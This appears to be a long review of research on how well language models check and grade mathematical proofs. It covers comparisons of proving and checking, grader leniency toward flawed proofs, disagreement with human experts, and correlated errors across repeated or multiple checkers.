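The second effect is much less certain than the first. With eleven models, a rank correlation has to be beyond about ±0.62 to be significant at the 5% level, and −0.492 isn't. The correlation also depends heavily on GPT-5.5, whose two entries have the two best proving scores and the two lowest TPRs. Without those entries, the correlation between proving and TPR is only −0.08, while the correlation with TNR is still 0.64. The negative correlation may therefore reflect the strictness of a single model.

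The sample is also small. The published rates imply that 46 of the 91 proofs were valid and 45 were flawed, so a few unusual proofs could change a model's score by several points.

Grading errors also complicate the comparison between proving and checking on this benchmark. Kong and colleagues graded the proving test with a checker they had trained themselves, which accepts a proof only if eight separate passes all accept it. The checker had access to reference solutions, but it still makes mistakes, and these affect every proving score.

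They also chose hard material for both tests. They had Intern-S2 judge each candidate proof several times, then dropped the problems whose proofs it consistently accepted and the proofs that were trivial to judge. Intern-S2 had judged most of the remaining proofs inconsistently. This filtering makes the benchmark more informative about difficult cases, but it lowers the proving and checking scores by unknown amounts. With a different filter, either score could have come out higher. The correlations are probably more reliable than the scores themselves, since every model took the same test.

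### Harder problems and stronger provers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how checking changes with the problem and the prover. Fifteen models wrote 64 solutions to every problem. Each model then judged eight solutions per problem from every model, half of them correct where possible. The tasks included 2,347 mathematics problems, all with final answers that a program could compare, and were easier to check than proofs. The models were GPT-4o and open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, so the exact figures are out of date.

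Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. On easier problems, checkers accepted a larger share of the correct solutions, but the share of incorrect solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues suggest that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the checker's own answer is more likely to be wrong, and the checker would then reject a correct solution because the answers differ.

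The prover's strength mainly affected TNR, the share of wrong solutions that the checker rejected. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If it accepted 95% of correct solutions in both cases, an acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by about 3.0 for the weaker prover and only about 1.1 for the stronger one. In the examples Zhou and colleagues looked at, weak provers contradicted themselves, which gave the checker an obvious reason to reject. Strong provers might miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the result looked well structured.

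The same thing happened with the competition solutions in *Hard2Verify*. All three models caught errors more easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest prover, than in those of the other two. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had their lowest TNR on Gemini's solutions.

A model can therefore look like a good or poor checker depending on whose work it judges. This matters especially when a model checks itself, because as it improves, it gets better at checking but its errors also get harder to find. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) advises against using strong reasoning models as their own checkers, because training them to reason added little to their gains from self-checking.

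Zhou and colleagues also compared each model's checking with its ability to solve problems. They measured checking by balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, for which 50% is chance. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter checker with GPT-4o also helped little when the solutions came from strong provers. These results are consistent with Kong and colleagues' finding that proving and checking are related, but suggest that checking can stop improving with proving ability on the problems that are hardest for the models.

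### When solving looks easier than checking

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reaches the opposite conclusion from *Hard2Verify*. On multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and multi-step problems, models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected incorrect ones, and missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. They judged more accurately when given explicit criteria.

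This result is strange for tasks with a single right answer, because a model can check an answer by solving the problem again. If it solves a problem 80% of the time, this method accepts a right answer 80% of the time. It rejects a wrong answer at least 80% of the time, because the model's new answer differs from the proposed one whenever the new answer is right, and usually even when it is wrong. The model's verdicts should therefore be right at least 80% of the time.

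One explanation is that a plausible solution misleads the model into not solving the problem independently. Another is that hard problems can make up a larger share of the checking test than of the solving test. Suppose a model always solves 80 of 100 problems and never solves the other 20. The checking test uses 20 problems of each kind, with one correct and one incorrect answer for each. If the model checks answers by solving the problems again, it judges every answer to the easier problems correctly. On the harder ones its own answer is always wrong, so it typically rejects both answers and is right half the time. It gets 75% of its verdicts right, compared with 80% of its solutions, even though the answers it was shown didn't mislead it. The same model would score higher at checking if the test contained a larger share of easy problems.

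These studies could disagree even if their models behaved alike, because they measure checking differently. *Hard2Verify* compares the accuracy of a checker's verdicts on steps with the share of steps that were correct, and a checker can match that share by accepting every step. A test that balances correct and incorrect solutions removes this advantage and can also give more weight to problems the model finds hard.

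### Different chance levels

A model with no mathematical ability will almost never write a valid proof by luck, so the chance level for proving is close to zero. The same model can get half of its verdicts on proofs right by guessing at random, which gives a balanced F1 of 50. A score of 60 is therefore excellent for a prover on hard problems but mediocre for a checker.

We can adjust for this by using TPR + TNR − 100, with both rates in percentage points. The result is 0 for a coin flip, 0 for a checker that accepts everything and 100 for a perfect checker. Applied to the verdicts in the main results of Kong and colleagues, it gives:

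| Model | All 245 problems proved | Balanced F1 | TPR + TNR − 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 76 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% | 74 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56% | 54 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41% | 64 | 43 |

Three of the four models look better at checking than at proving when scored with balanced F1, but three of the four look better at proving after the adjustment. Both results come from the same verdicts, so the data can't show which skill is stronger until someone justifies a particular scale.

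The adjusted score isn't the right scale either, because a score of 50 may be harder to reach on one test than on the other. We could also lower the chance level by counting a problem as successfully checked only if the model judges several proofs of it correctly. Suppose a checker gets 76% of verdicts right and its errors are independent. With two proofs per problem, it succeeds on about 58% of problems. With five, it succeeds on about 25%, while a coin flip succeeds on 3%. Whether this checker looks better or worse than a prover that solves half of the problems therefore depends on how many proofs per problem the researchers choose.

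### A fairer comparison

A fairer study would choose its problems without looking at how models perform on them. Each model would write several proofs of every statement, and experts would grade them all by one written standard for omissions, without knowing which model wrote which proof. The models would then judge these proofs by the same standard. Every statement in the checking test should have both valid and flawed proofs, so that a model can't do well by guessing from a problem's difficulty. The study should also report results separately for a model's own proofs and other models' proofs, because the prover's strength has a large effect on TNR.

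A fair comparison also gives the model a similar amount of computation for both tasks. In *Hard2Verify*, gpt-oss-120b's balanced F1 score for checking steps rose from 61 at low reasoning effort to 75 at high. If a model spends an hour writing a proof and a minute checking one, the comparison understates how well it can check.

The most informative test would use statements the model can't prove. Researchers could collect many statements that it failed to prove in ten attempts, then show it valid and flawed proofs of each. If checking is as hard as proving, the model should be close to chance, accepting flawed proofs about as often as valid ones. If it accepts most of the valid proofs and rejects most of the flawed ones, it can check proofs it couldn't find. It should also have to name the fatal step whenever it rejects a proof, so that rejecting a flawed proof over a harmless step doesn't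 count as a success.

The researchers could do the same with statements that the model proves every time. If it still accepts flawed proofs of these statements, even though it knows the mathematics needed to prove them, its checking is worse than its proving. Neither test requires measuring the two skills on a common scale.

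## Which flawed proofs do model graders accept?

To find out which flawed proofs a model accepts, researchers need experts to grade the same proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues concluded that models grade competition proofs about as well as people do, but in a later test on university mathematics, a leading model accepted more than a third of the flawed proofs.

### Near-human accuracy on competition problems

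Dekoninck and colleagues assembled the Open Proof Corpus, a set of 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from school competitions such as the IMO. The thirteen judges who labelled the proofs correct or incorrect had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it.

The researchers tested models as checkers on 292 proofs they had set aside, 36% of them correct, without showing the models a reference solution. GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% when it judged each proof five times and the majority decided. The claim that models grade at a human level is based on comparing these figures with how often two human judges agreed with each other, which was 90.4% of the time.

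The human figure comes from double-graded proofs across the whole corpus rather than from these 292, though this probably makes little difference. If a human label is wrong 5% of the time, even a perfect checker would match only 95% of the labels. GPT-5's match of 90.8% then implies an error rate of about 4.7%, assuming that its errors are independent of the judges'. The small size of the test matters more than the source of the human figure, because it gives the 90.8% a margin of 3.3 points either way. GPT-5's error rate could therefore be anything from about 1% to 8%.

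Other models did much worse. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 70.6% of the labels with a single pass and GPT-4.1 only 61.4%, less than the 64% a checker would get by rejecting every proof. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on harder material. On 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, GPT-5 matched 83.6% of the labels and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 70.9%, down from 85.4%.

Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between accepting a flawed proof and rejecting a valid one. At 90.8% accuracy, GPT-5 gave about 27 wrong verdicts on roughly 105 valid and 187 flawed proofs. The share of its accepted proofs that were flawed could be anywhere from zero, if all 27 errors were rejections of valid proofs, to one in five, if all 27 were acceptances of flawed ones.

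### Good averages and wrong verdicts

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade solutions to 60 olympiad-style problems, half of them easier and half harder. They gave the grader a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem, and it scored each solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Fourteen models each wrote one solution per problem, 840 in total, and human experts marked them all.

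The researchers then compared each model's average mark from the grader with its average from the experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones, where 1 means that the averages lie exactly on a rising straight line. This shows that the grader is good at ranking models, but it could still be wrong about many single proofs. In the following invented example, four models write ten proofs each:

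| Model | Valid proofs | Proofs the grader accepts | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

For each model, the grader accepts two more proofs in total than it should, so the correlation between the second and third columns is exactly 1. But the grader gets 14 of the 40 verdicts wrong and accepts 11 of the 24 flawed proofs. The correlation doesn't reflect these errors because a constant excess has no effect on it, and because rejecting a correct proof offsets accepting a flawed one in each model's total.

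A few unusually strong models can also produce a high correlation. On the harder problems, two versions of Gemini Deep Think scored 37.6% and 65.7%, and the other twelve models scored below 25%. If a grader gave the two Deep Think models their correct averages and every other model 12%, the correlation would still be about 0.90. Across 170 internal Google systems, the real grader's correlation with the experts was 0.87.

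For single proofs, Luong and colleagues drew up a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the grader gave each mark to proofs with a given expert mark. The most common confusion was between "incorrect" (0 points) and "partial" (1 point). This hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a proof is valid, because a proof with either mark is invalid. But Luong and colleagues also report that the grader generally marked too high, and they recommend that people check its results on individual proofs.

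Luong and colleagues also released 1,000 marked solutions to the harder problems and asked models to sort them into four categories (correct, almost, partial and incorrect) without seeing a reference solution. The categories were roughly equal in size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The most accurate model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. Luong and colleagues attribute the contrast with the high correlations to the lack of reference solutions and guidelines in this test, and to averaging over 30 problems, which smooths out errors on single proofs.

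### Graders of university mathematics

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used 272 problems from ten university subjects, including analysis, algebra and graph theory. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs. The 48 human experts all had at least PhD-level coursework in mathematics or theoretical computer science. Where possible, two experts marked each proof independently and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then marked the same proofs, using problem-specific rubrics that the experts had revised to match their own standards. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

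| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

(The approximate numbers follow from the other columns.)

DeepSeek-V3 matched the experts' pass rate most closely of the seven, passing only 4.5 percentage points more proofs than they did, but about a fifth of its verdicts were wrong. In every 1,000 proofs, it accepted about 128 flawed ones and rejected about 83 valid ones.

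An acceptance from GPT-5.2 Pro multiplied the odds that a proof was valid by about 2.4, while an acceptance from Llama multiplied them by only 1.3. These models are no longer current, but GPT-5.5 still accepted 27% of the flawed proofs in AdvancedMathBench.

The graders seemed lenient in some subjects and harsh in others. On average, Llama's marks were 0.36 higher than the experts' in combinatorics, and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 lower in complex analysis. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models reward combinatorial arguments that look rigorous, but penalise complex analysis proofs for leaving out routine steps that specialists take for granted.

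That may be true, but a grader with the same error rates in every subject would produce a similar pattern. Suppose it accepts 40% of flawed proofs and rejects 10% of valid ones. In a subject where 30% of the proofs are valid, it passes 55%, which is 25 points too many. In a subject where 95% are valid, it passes 87.5%, which is 7.5 points too few. The provers wrote far more flawed proofs in combinatorics than in complex analysis, where the strongest provers were almost always right. To show that graders are more lenient in one subject, the researchers would need to compare the two error rates subject by subject.

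### Proofs that have the expected form

The experts gave 0.75 to many of the flawed proofs in analysis. These proofs had a sound structure and looked plausible, but contained a subtle, fatal gap, such as confusing pointwise with uniform convergence. A sequence of functions converges pointwise if it converges at every point, and uniformly if it also gets close to its limit everywhere at once.

For example, a proof might say, "Each function in the sequence is continuous, and the sequence converges at every point. By the uniform limit theorem, the limit is continuous." The theorem requires uniform convergence, but the proof has only shown pointwise convergence. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions x, x², x³ and so on are all continuous, but their limit is 0 everywhere except at x = 1, where it is 1, so the limit isn't continuous. To notice the gap, a grader has to compare the theorem's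 conditions with what the proof has shown, as well as check that the theorem is relevant and gives the stated conclusion.

The olympiad grader missed a simpler error. The problem was to prove x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt for positive numbers that satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. Writing p for xyzt, the solution used the standard inequality

x + y + z + t ≥ 4 × p^(1/4)

and substituted it into the condition to get 8 × p^(1/4) ≥ p. This doesn't follow. Both inequalities give a lower limit for the sum x + y + z + t, and knowing that a number is larger than two others doesn't tell us which of the two is larger. With x = 81 and y = z = t = 1, the condition is 168 ≥ 81, which is true, but the "result" is 24 ≥ 81. The human expert gave the solution no points. The grader, which had a reference solution, repeated the substitution in its report without objecting.

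A reader could refute this step with one counterexample, but the error is easy to overlook because many correct solutions to such problems begin by substituting a standard inequality into a given condition.

Gonzalez and colleagues found a similar difference in the graders' comments on university proofs. Human experts took off marks for broken logical dependencies, missing assumptions, false premises and irrelevant proofs. The models often gave partial credit for persuasive structure or for following the prompt. For example, in one algorithms problem, a prover assumed without justification that a graph was finite, which allowed its induction to end. The proof has all the parts of an induction but proves a weaker statement than the one required.

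Giving credit for doing what the prompt asked is especially risky if the statement to be proved is false. Suppose an exam mistakenly asks students to prove that every pointwise limit of continuous functions is continuous. One solver gives the sequence xⁿ on [0, 1] as a counterexample. Another writes the usual proof for uniform convergence and assumes uniformity without saying so. If the marking scheme gives points for each stage of the usual proof, a grader that looks for those stages will give the second solver full marks and the first none. To mark both correctly, the grader has to consider whether the statement is true before it looks for a proof.

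Provers do write proofs of false theorems, as GPT-5 did in the BrokenMath test. If the grader then rewards the expected form, the user receives a high score for a proof of a false theorem.

A proof's typesetting could also influence a grader. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher marks to proofs with more LaTeX, the code that mathematicians use to typeset formulas. However, the correlations were only about 0.16, so the amount of LaTeX explains less than 3% of the variation in their marks. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency and still accepted 38% of the flawed proofs.

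More detailed instructions don't seem to help much. Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric, with instructions to penalise advanced theorems that a course hadn't covered. The correlation between its marks and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. They infer that the model mostly applies its own standards for proofs, regardless of the rubric. The small change is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the experts only marked by the first rubric. If few proofs used a forbidden theorem, a grader that followed the second rubric perfectly would also have changed few marks.

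### Three cheap judges

A user can reduce false acceptances by requiring several models to accept a proof. Grayzel (2026) tested this in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, using three inexpensive open models on the 1,000 olympiad solutions that Luong and colleagues had released. He counted a proof as valid if it got at least 6 of 7 points. By this standard, human experts had passed 341 proofs and failed 659. The models were given a reference solution but no marking scheme.

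The table gives the number of errors for each model and for two ways of combining the models. Some of the counts are calculated from the rates Grayzel reports.

| Judge | False acceptances (of 659) | False alarms (of 341) | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 16 | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 38 | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 64 | 81% | 90% |
| Majority of the three | 107 | 30 | 91% | 84% |
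| All three must accept | 45 | 76 | 78% | 93% |

Requiring all three judges to accept a proof leads to 121 wrong verdicts, slightly fewer than the 127 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone, but Grayzel considers this difference too small to be meaningful. The unanimous rule clearly changes the kind of error, accepting 62 fewer flawed proofs than the majority rule but rejecting 46 more valid ones. Acceptance by all three judges multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by about 11, compared with about 5.6 for a majority and 3.4 for Gemma alone.

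Even so, the human expert had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three judges accepted. If the judges' errors had been independent, the chance of all three accepting a flawed proof would have been about 0.5% (the product of their false acceptance rates, 28%, 18% and 10%). That would be about three proofs out of 659, but all three wrongly accepted 45. Some proofs are more convincing than others, or closer to the borderline.

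The error rates also depended on which proofs were judged. On ProofBench, a separate collection of 435 solutions, the unanimous rule accepted only about 2% of the flawed proofs but rejected about 41% of the valid ones. Gemma was the worst single judge on the first collection and the best on ProofBench, while DeepSeek went from best to worst. Both collections contain olympiad problems, yet a user who picked the best judge on one would have picked the worst for the other.

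### Grading with a solution at hand

Grayzel also compared the cheap models with two expensive ones on 200 of the proofs. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts' pass or fail decision on 87.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. Rejecting every proof would have matched the experts on 71.5%. The differences between the three models are within the margin of error. Grading all 200 proofs cost 32 cents with GPT-OSS and about 32 dollars with Claude.

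In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, where judges had no reference solution, small models were roughly 10% less accurate than large ones. Grayzel thinks the gap disappeared in his test because the judges had a reference solution, which left them less to work out. A judge can use the reference to see which ideas a proof needs and look for them in the submission. Otherwise, it may have to work out whether an unfamiliar lemma is true.

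The Open Proof Corpus provides some evidence against this explanation. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight models the official solutions, accuracy changed by −2.7 to +4.7 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5 went from 89.3% to 89.0%. Perhaps the models could already solve many of these problems, or remembered the published solutions from training, so the official solutions added little. If so, a reference solution would matter most on problems the checker can't solve.

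Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models on proofs with deliberate errors. They produced 48 solutions by inserting subtle flaws, such as a lemma used without justification, into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two annotators marked each of the 48 from 0 to 7.

The main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It counts a four-point error 16 times as much as a one-point error. Agreement between the annotators was 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none scored above 0.53 without them.

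Three of the four models examined most closely graded too generously even with the full information. When asked for a single mark, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. Two extra points are enough to raise a proof's mark from the level for a serious gap (4 points) to the level for a minor error (6 points).

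Ospanov and colleagues then had each model write a justification for every possible mark and choose between them. Kimi's average excess fell from 2.2 points to 0.2, but its kappa rose only from 0.20 to 0.35. So general leniency didn't cause most of Kimi's disagreement with the annotators, and subtracting two points from every mark wouldn't have fixed it.

A reference solution can even make a grader more lenient. Ospanov and colleagues also tested two Qwen models, with reasoning mode switched off, on flawed proofs that another model had written by altering the reference solutions. Without a reference, the 27B model gave 3.4 points too few on average. With a reference and a marking scheme, it gave 1.5 too many. The 9B model gave 0.6 points too many on average without them and 3.2 too many with them. The graders may have given higher marks because they mainly compared each proof with its reference,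 and most of the text matched. The marking scheme may also have contributed.

Model graders can also make the opposite mistake and mark down a good proof that looks nothing like the reference. Luong and colleagues describe a geometry solution that took an entirely new approach. Its key lemma was false as stated because it left out a condition, but the lemma was easy to prove once the condition was added, and the rest of the solution was complete. The human expert gave the solution 6 points, while the model grader labeled the argument fundamentally flawed and gave it 0.

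Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) also saw this with students' proofs in *When LLMs Help*. They gave o3-mini the instructor's solution and a rubric, and had it grade 30 submissions from a university course. Graduate teaching assistants agreed with undergraduate teaching assistants on the quality of the solutions 87% of the time, and with the model 67% of the time. The model often found real mistakes but penalised them more heavily than the teaching assistants did, and it sometimes took off marks because the student's approach differed from the instructor's. The study covers a single problem and an older model, so the reasons for the disagreements are more informative than the percentages.

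These results are useful for grading exams, where a solution is already known. They don't show that a model can certify a proof of an open problem, because nobody has a correct proof to compare it with. The unanimous rule's true negative rate of 93%, for example, was measured on olympiad problems with known solutions.

### When the experts disagree

Some of the errors attributed to models may be mistakes or borderline decisions by the human graders. Mathematicians in earlier experiments disagreed about how much a proof may leave out, and olympiad graders also disagree about marks. The two annotators of the deliberately flawed solutions gave the same mark to 58% of them and differed by at most one point on 85%.

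Partial credit accounts for many of the disputes in Grayzel's study. Of the 45 proofs that all three judges accepted and the human expert failed, 32 had an expert mark of 4 or 5, and the other 13 had 3 or less. The judges could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, so they had to give a 4- or 5-point proof either 1 or 6, and 6 was a pass. This makes the judges look more sensible, but it doesn't much help someone who needs a valid proof, because a proof that gets 4 points still has a substantial gap.

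Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, mark 40 of the 121 disputed proofs again without seeing the earlier marks. It agreed with the human expert on 15 of 25 false acceptances and on 7 of 15 false alarms. The reasons it gave often concerned a single technical decision, such as whether an olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proving it. This suggests that many of the disputed proofs are borderline. The new marks can't establish whether the expert or the original model was right, because GPT-5.5 might make the same mistakes as the other models.

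Human labels can also depend on models in less obvious ways. While building the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing their judges o4-mini's list of possible problems in each proof. The judges said this helped them find errors. It could also have made their labels agree more with models' verdicts, but o4-mini's agreement with the judges didn't change significantly once they had the lists.

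A rough calculation shows how much of a grader's measured error rate could come from wrong expert labels. Suppose that 36% of the proofs in a test are valid and that the experts mislabel 5% of all proofs at random. A perfect checker would then appear to accept about 3% of the flawed proofs and reject about 9% of the valid ones. Mislabeling at this rate could account for almost half of the 7% false acceptance rate of Grayzel's unanimous rule, but for very little of GPT-5.2 Pro's 38% on university proofs.

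Borderline marks could also explain some of the 38%, because a proof the experts gave 0.75 counts as a false acceptance if the model gives it 0.9. But the models showed the same pattern of leniency when Gonzalez and colleagues asked them for a pass or fail.

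## Do checkers share the prover's blind spots?

In Grayzel's study, three models from different companies wrongly accepted the same 45 olympiad proofs, although independent errors would have produced only about three such cases. A second checker therefore adds less than its own error rate suggests. One possible reason for the overlap is that models hold the same false beliefs about mathematics.

A model that treats a false lemma as true can use it when writing a proof and accept it when checking one. For example, a polynomial in one variable that is always positive has a smallest value. A model might wrongly extend this to two variables, but x² + (xy − 1)² is a counterexample. It is always positive because x and xy − 1 cannot both be zero. Setting y = 1/x makes it equal to x², which can be as close to zero as we like, so it has no smallest value.

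Suppose a proof begins, "Let m be the smallest value of the positive polynomial p(x, y)." A checker that also wrongly believes every positive polynomial has a smallest value will accept this line however carefully it reads. A different model may accept it too if it learned the same belief from similar training data. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a way of using models for research in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma shared by the proposer and the verifier would pass undetected.

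### Shared errors and familiar arguments

A checker could also accept a flawed proof because the argument resembles what it would have written itself. We can distinguish this from a shared error by asking the model about the lemma separately. If it answers that every positive polynomial has a smallest value, it shares the error, and rewording the proof won't help. If it gives a counterexample but still accepts the proof, something about the presentation or context caused it to miss the error.

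*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work. The models caught the same errors when someone else presented them, so false beliefs can't explain the misses.

*QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open problems, reports something similar. When a model wrote and checked a proof in one session, it still had its own reasoning in context and tended to accept it, an effect the paper calls "context contamination". Moving the check to a separate call fixed this, but the model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, so the developers later made the checking stage more independent. These observations come from building the system, not from a controlled comparison.

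### Why repeated checks can stop helping

Suppose a checker misses 30% of flawed proofs each time it reads them. If its misses are independent from one reading to the next, the chance that it misses a flawed proof eight times in a row is 0.3⁸, or less than 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose instead that 10% of the flawed proofs contain a flaw the checker never notices, and that it misses the others about 22% of the time. A single pass still misses 30% overall, but further passes help much less:

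| Passes | Flawed proofs missed, independent misses | Flawed proofs missed, 10% never noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 10.0% |

The first row is the same in both cases, so a benchmark that runs each checker once can't tell them apart.

Flaws that the checker never notices also limit how much its acceptance can raise the odds that a proof is valid. If 10% of invalid proofs have only such flaws, acceptance can multiply those odds by at most 1 / 0.10, or 10, even if the checker accepts every valid proof and however many passes it makes. If 30 of 100 proofs are valid, at most 81% of the accepted ones will be. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* calls this kind of limit a "blind-spot ceiling".

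### Rejecting a proof after one objection

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* proposes checking a proof several times and rejecting it if any pass finds a flaw. A majority vote would usually miss flaws that the checker notices only occasionally. If the checker has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw on each of 12 independent passes, it will notice the flaw at least once 99% of the time, but on more than half of the passes only 4% of the time. In the paper's tests, majority voting made almost no difference.

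The simplest version of their method repeats the same check of the whole proof. Another splits the proof into short chunks and asks the model to look for errors in one chunk at a time, with the full proof available as context. A progressive version starts with the whole proof, then checks its halves and quarters, and stops as soon as it finds an error. The table gives the balanced F1 scores of two fairly small models:

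| Checker | One pass | Twelve passes | Progressive, up to seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The progressive version did about as well as twelve full passes but used less than a third of the tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). It raised GPT-5-mini's TNR from about 68% to 84% and lowered its TPR from 92% to 86% on 300 of the olympiad solutions that Luong and colleagues released.

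This rule would be much less useful if the checker's false alarms were independent. GPT-5-mini accepted 92.3% of valid proofs in one pass, so only about 38% would have survived twelve independent passes, and its balanced F1 would have fallen to about 0.55. Its F1 rose to 0.87 instead, so most of its false alarms must have been about the same proofs each time. Correlated errors make some flaws hard to catch, but they also keep repeated checks from rejecting most valid proofs.

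Some of these apparent false alarms were correct. The researchers reviewed proofs that the annotators had labelled valid but the progressive method had rejected. In 8 of 10 cases for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 9 of 20 for GPT-5, the model had found a critical error or a gap that was hard to repair. This was true in only 1 of 20 cases for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 18 of its objections were nonsense. The researchers were assessing their own method, so other mathematicians might have agreed with fewer of the objections. Still, the review suggests that strong models catch some flaws that human graders miss.

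### Eight passes on advanced mathematics

Kong and colleagues used the same rule, with eight passes, for the checker that graded proofs in AdvancedMathBench. They tested it on 94 proofs that they had kept out of its training. The last column shows what would have happened if the passes had been independent:

| | One pass | Eight passes, measured | Eight passes, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNR | 77.0% | 85.0% | almost 100% |
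| TPR | 81.4% | 79.4% | 19% |
| Balanced F1 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 32 |

The passes were far from independent. One pass accepted 23% of the flawed proofs, and eight passes still accepted 15%, so about two thirds of the false acceptances remained.

The checker might still have been able to notice those flaws. If it notices a flaw on one pass in twenty, it has a 66% chance of missing it on eight passes in a row, and more passes would help. The checker may also allow an omission that the experts don't, in which case it would accept the proof every time without having overlooked anything. The sample is also small, and the rise in TNR corresponds to at most seven or eight proofs.

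This result also shows only that one checker tends to repeat its own mistakes across passes, not that the models that wrote the proofs share them. To test whether they do, researchers have to vary the relationship between prover and checker.

### Checking one's own work

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* tested 21 post-trained models, each of which checked its own solutions, solutions by other models in its family, and solutions by models from other families. The nine sets of tasks included two in mathematics, GSM8K and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Both have final answers that a program can check, so the study didn't test proofs.

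The researchers measured "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. This is much like Song and colleagues' gap. On average, models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from having a model from another family check them. Models that were better at solving the tasks were more likely to accept wrong solutions of their own or from their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. In both families where the researchers could compare models before and after training to reason, the training made models better at solving problems but reduced their gain from checking their own solutions.

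One possible explanation is that models prefer their own reasoning. Another is that strong models already check their work while solving a problem. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Keywords are a crude measure of checking, but if this one is roughly right, Qwen3 has already missed many of the errors in its solutions during a first check, so a second check by the same model should find relatively few of them.

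The researchers also measured how similar the models' solutions were by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions from provers whose solutions were similar to their own. Shared errors could explain this, but so could a preference for familiar arguments, because embeddings reflect both what a solution claims and how it is written. Another possible explanation is that strong models write similar solutions and also make subtler mistakes, which any checker would find hard to catch.

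The evidence from proofs is less clear. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at checking its own solutions than those of the other two provers, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. With only three provers, we can't separate the effect of checking one's own work from differences in how hard each prover's errors are to find.

### Models that give the same wrong answers

If different models tend to make the same mistakes, using another company's model as a checker won't fully solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong:

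| | HELM leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

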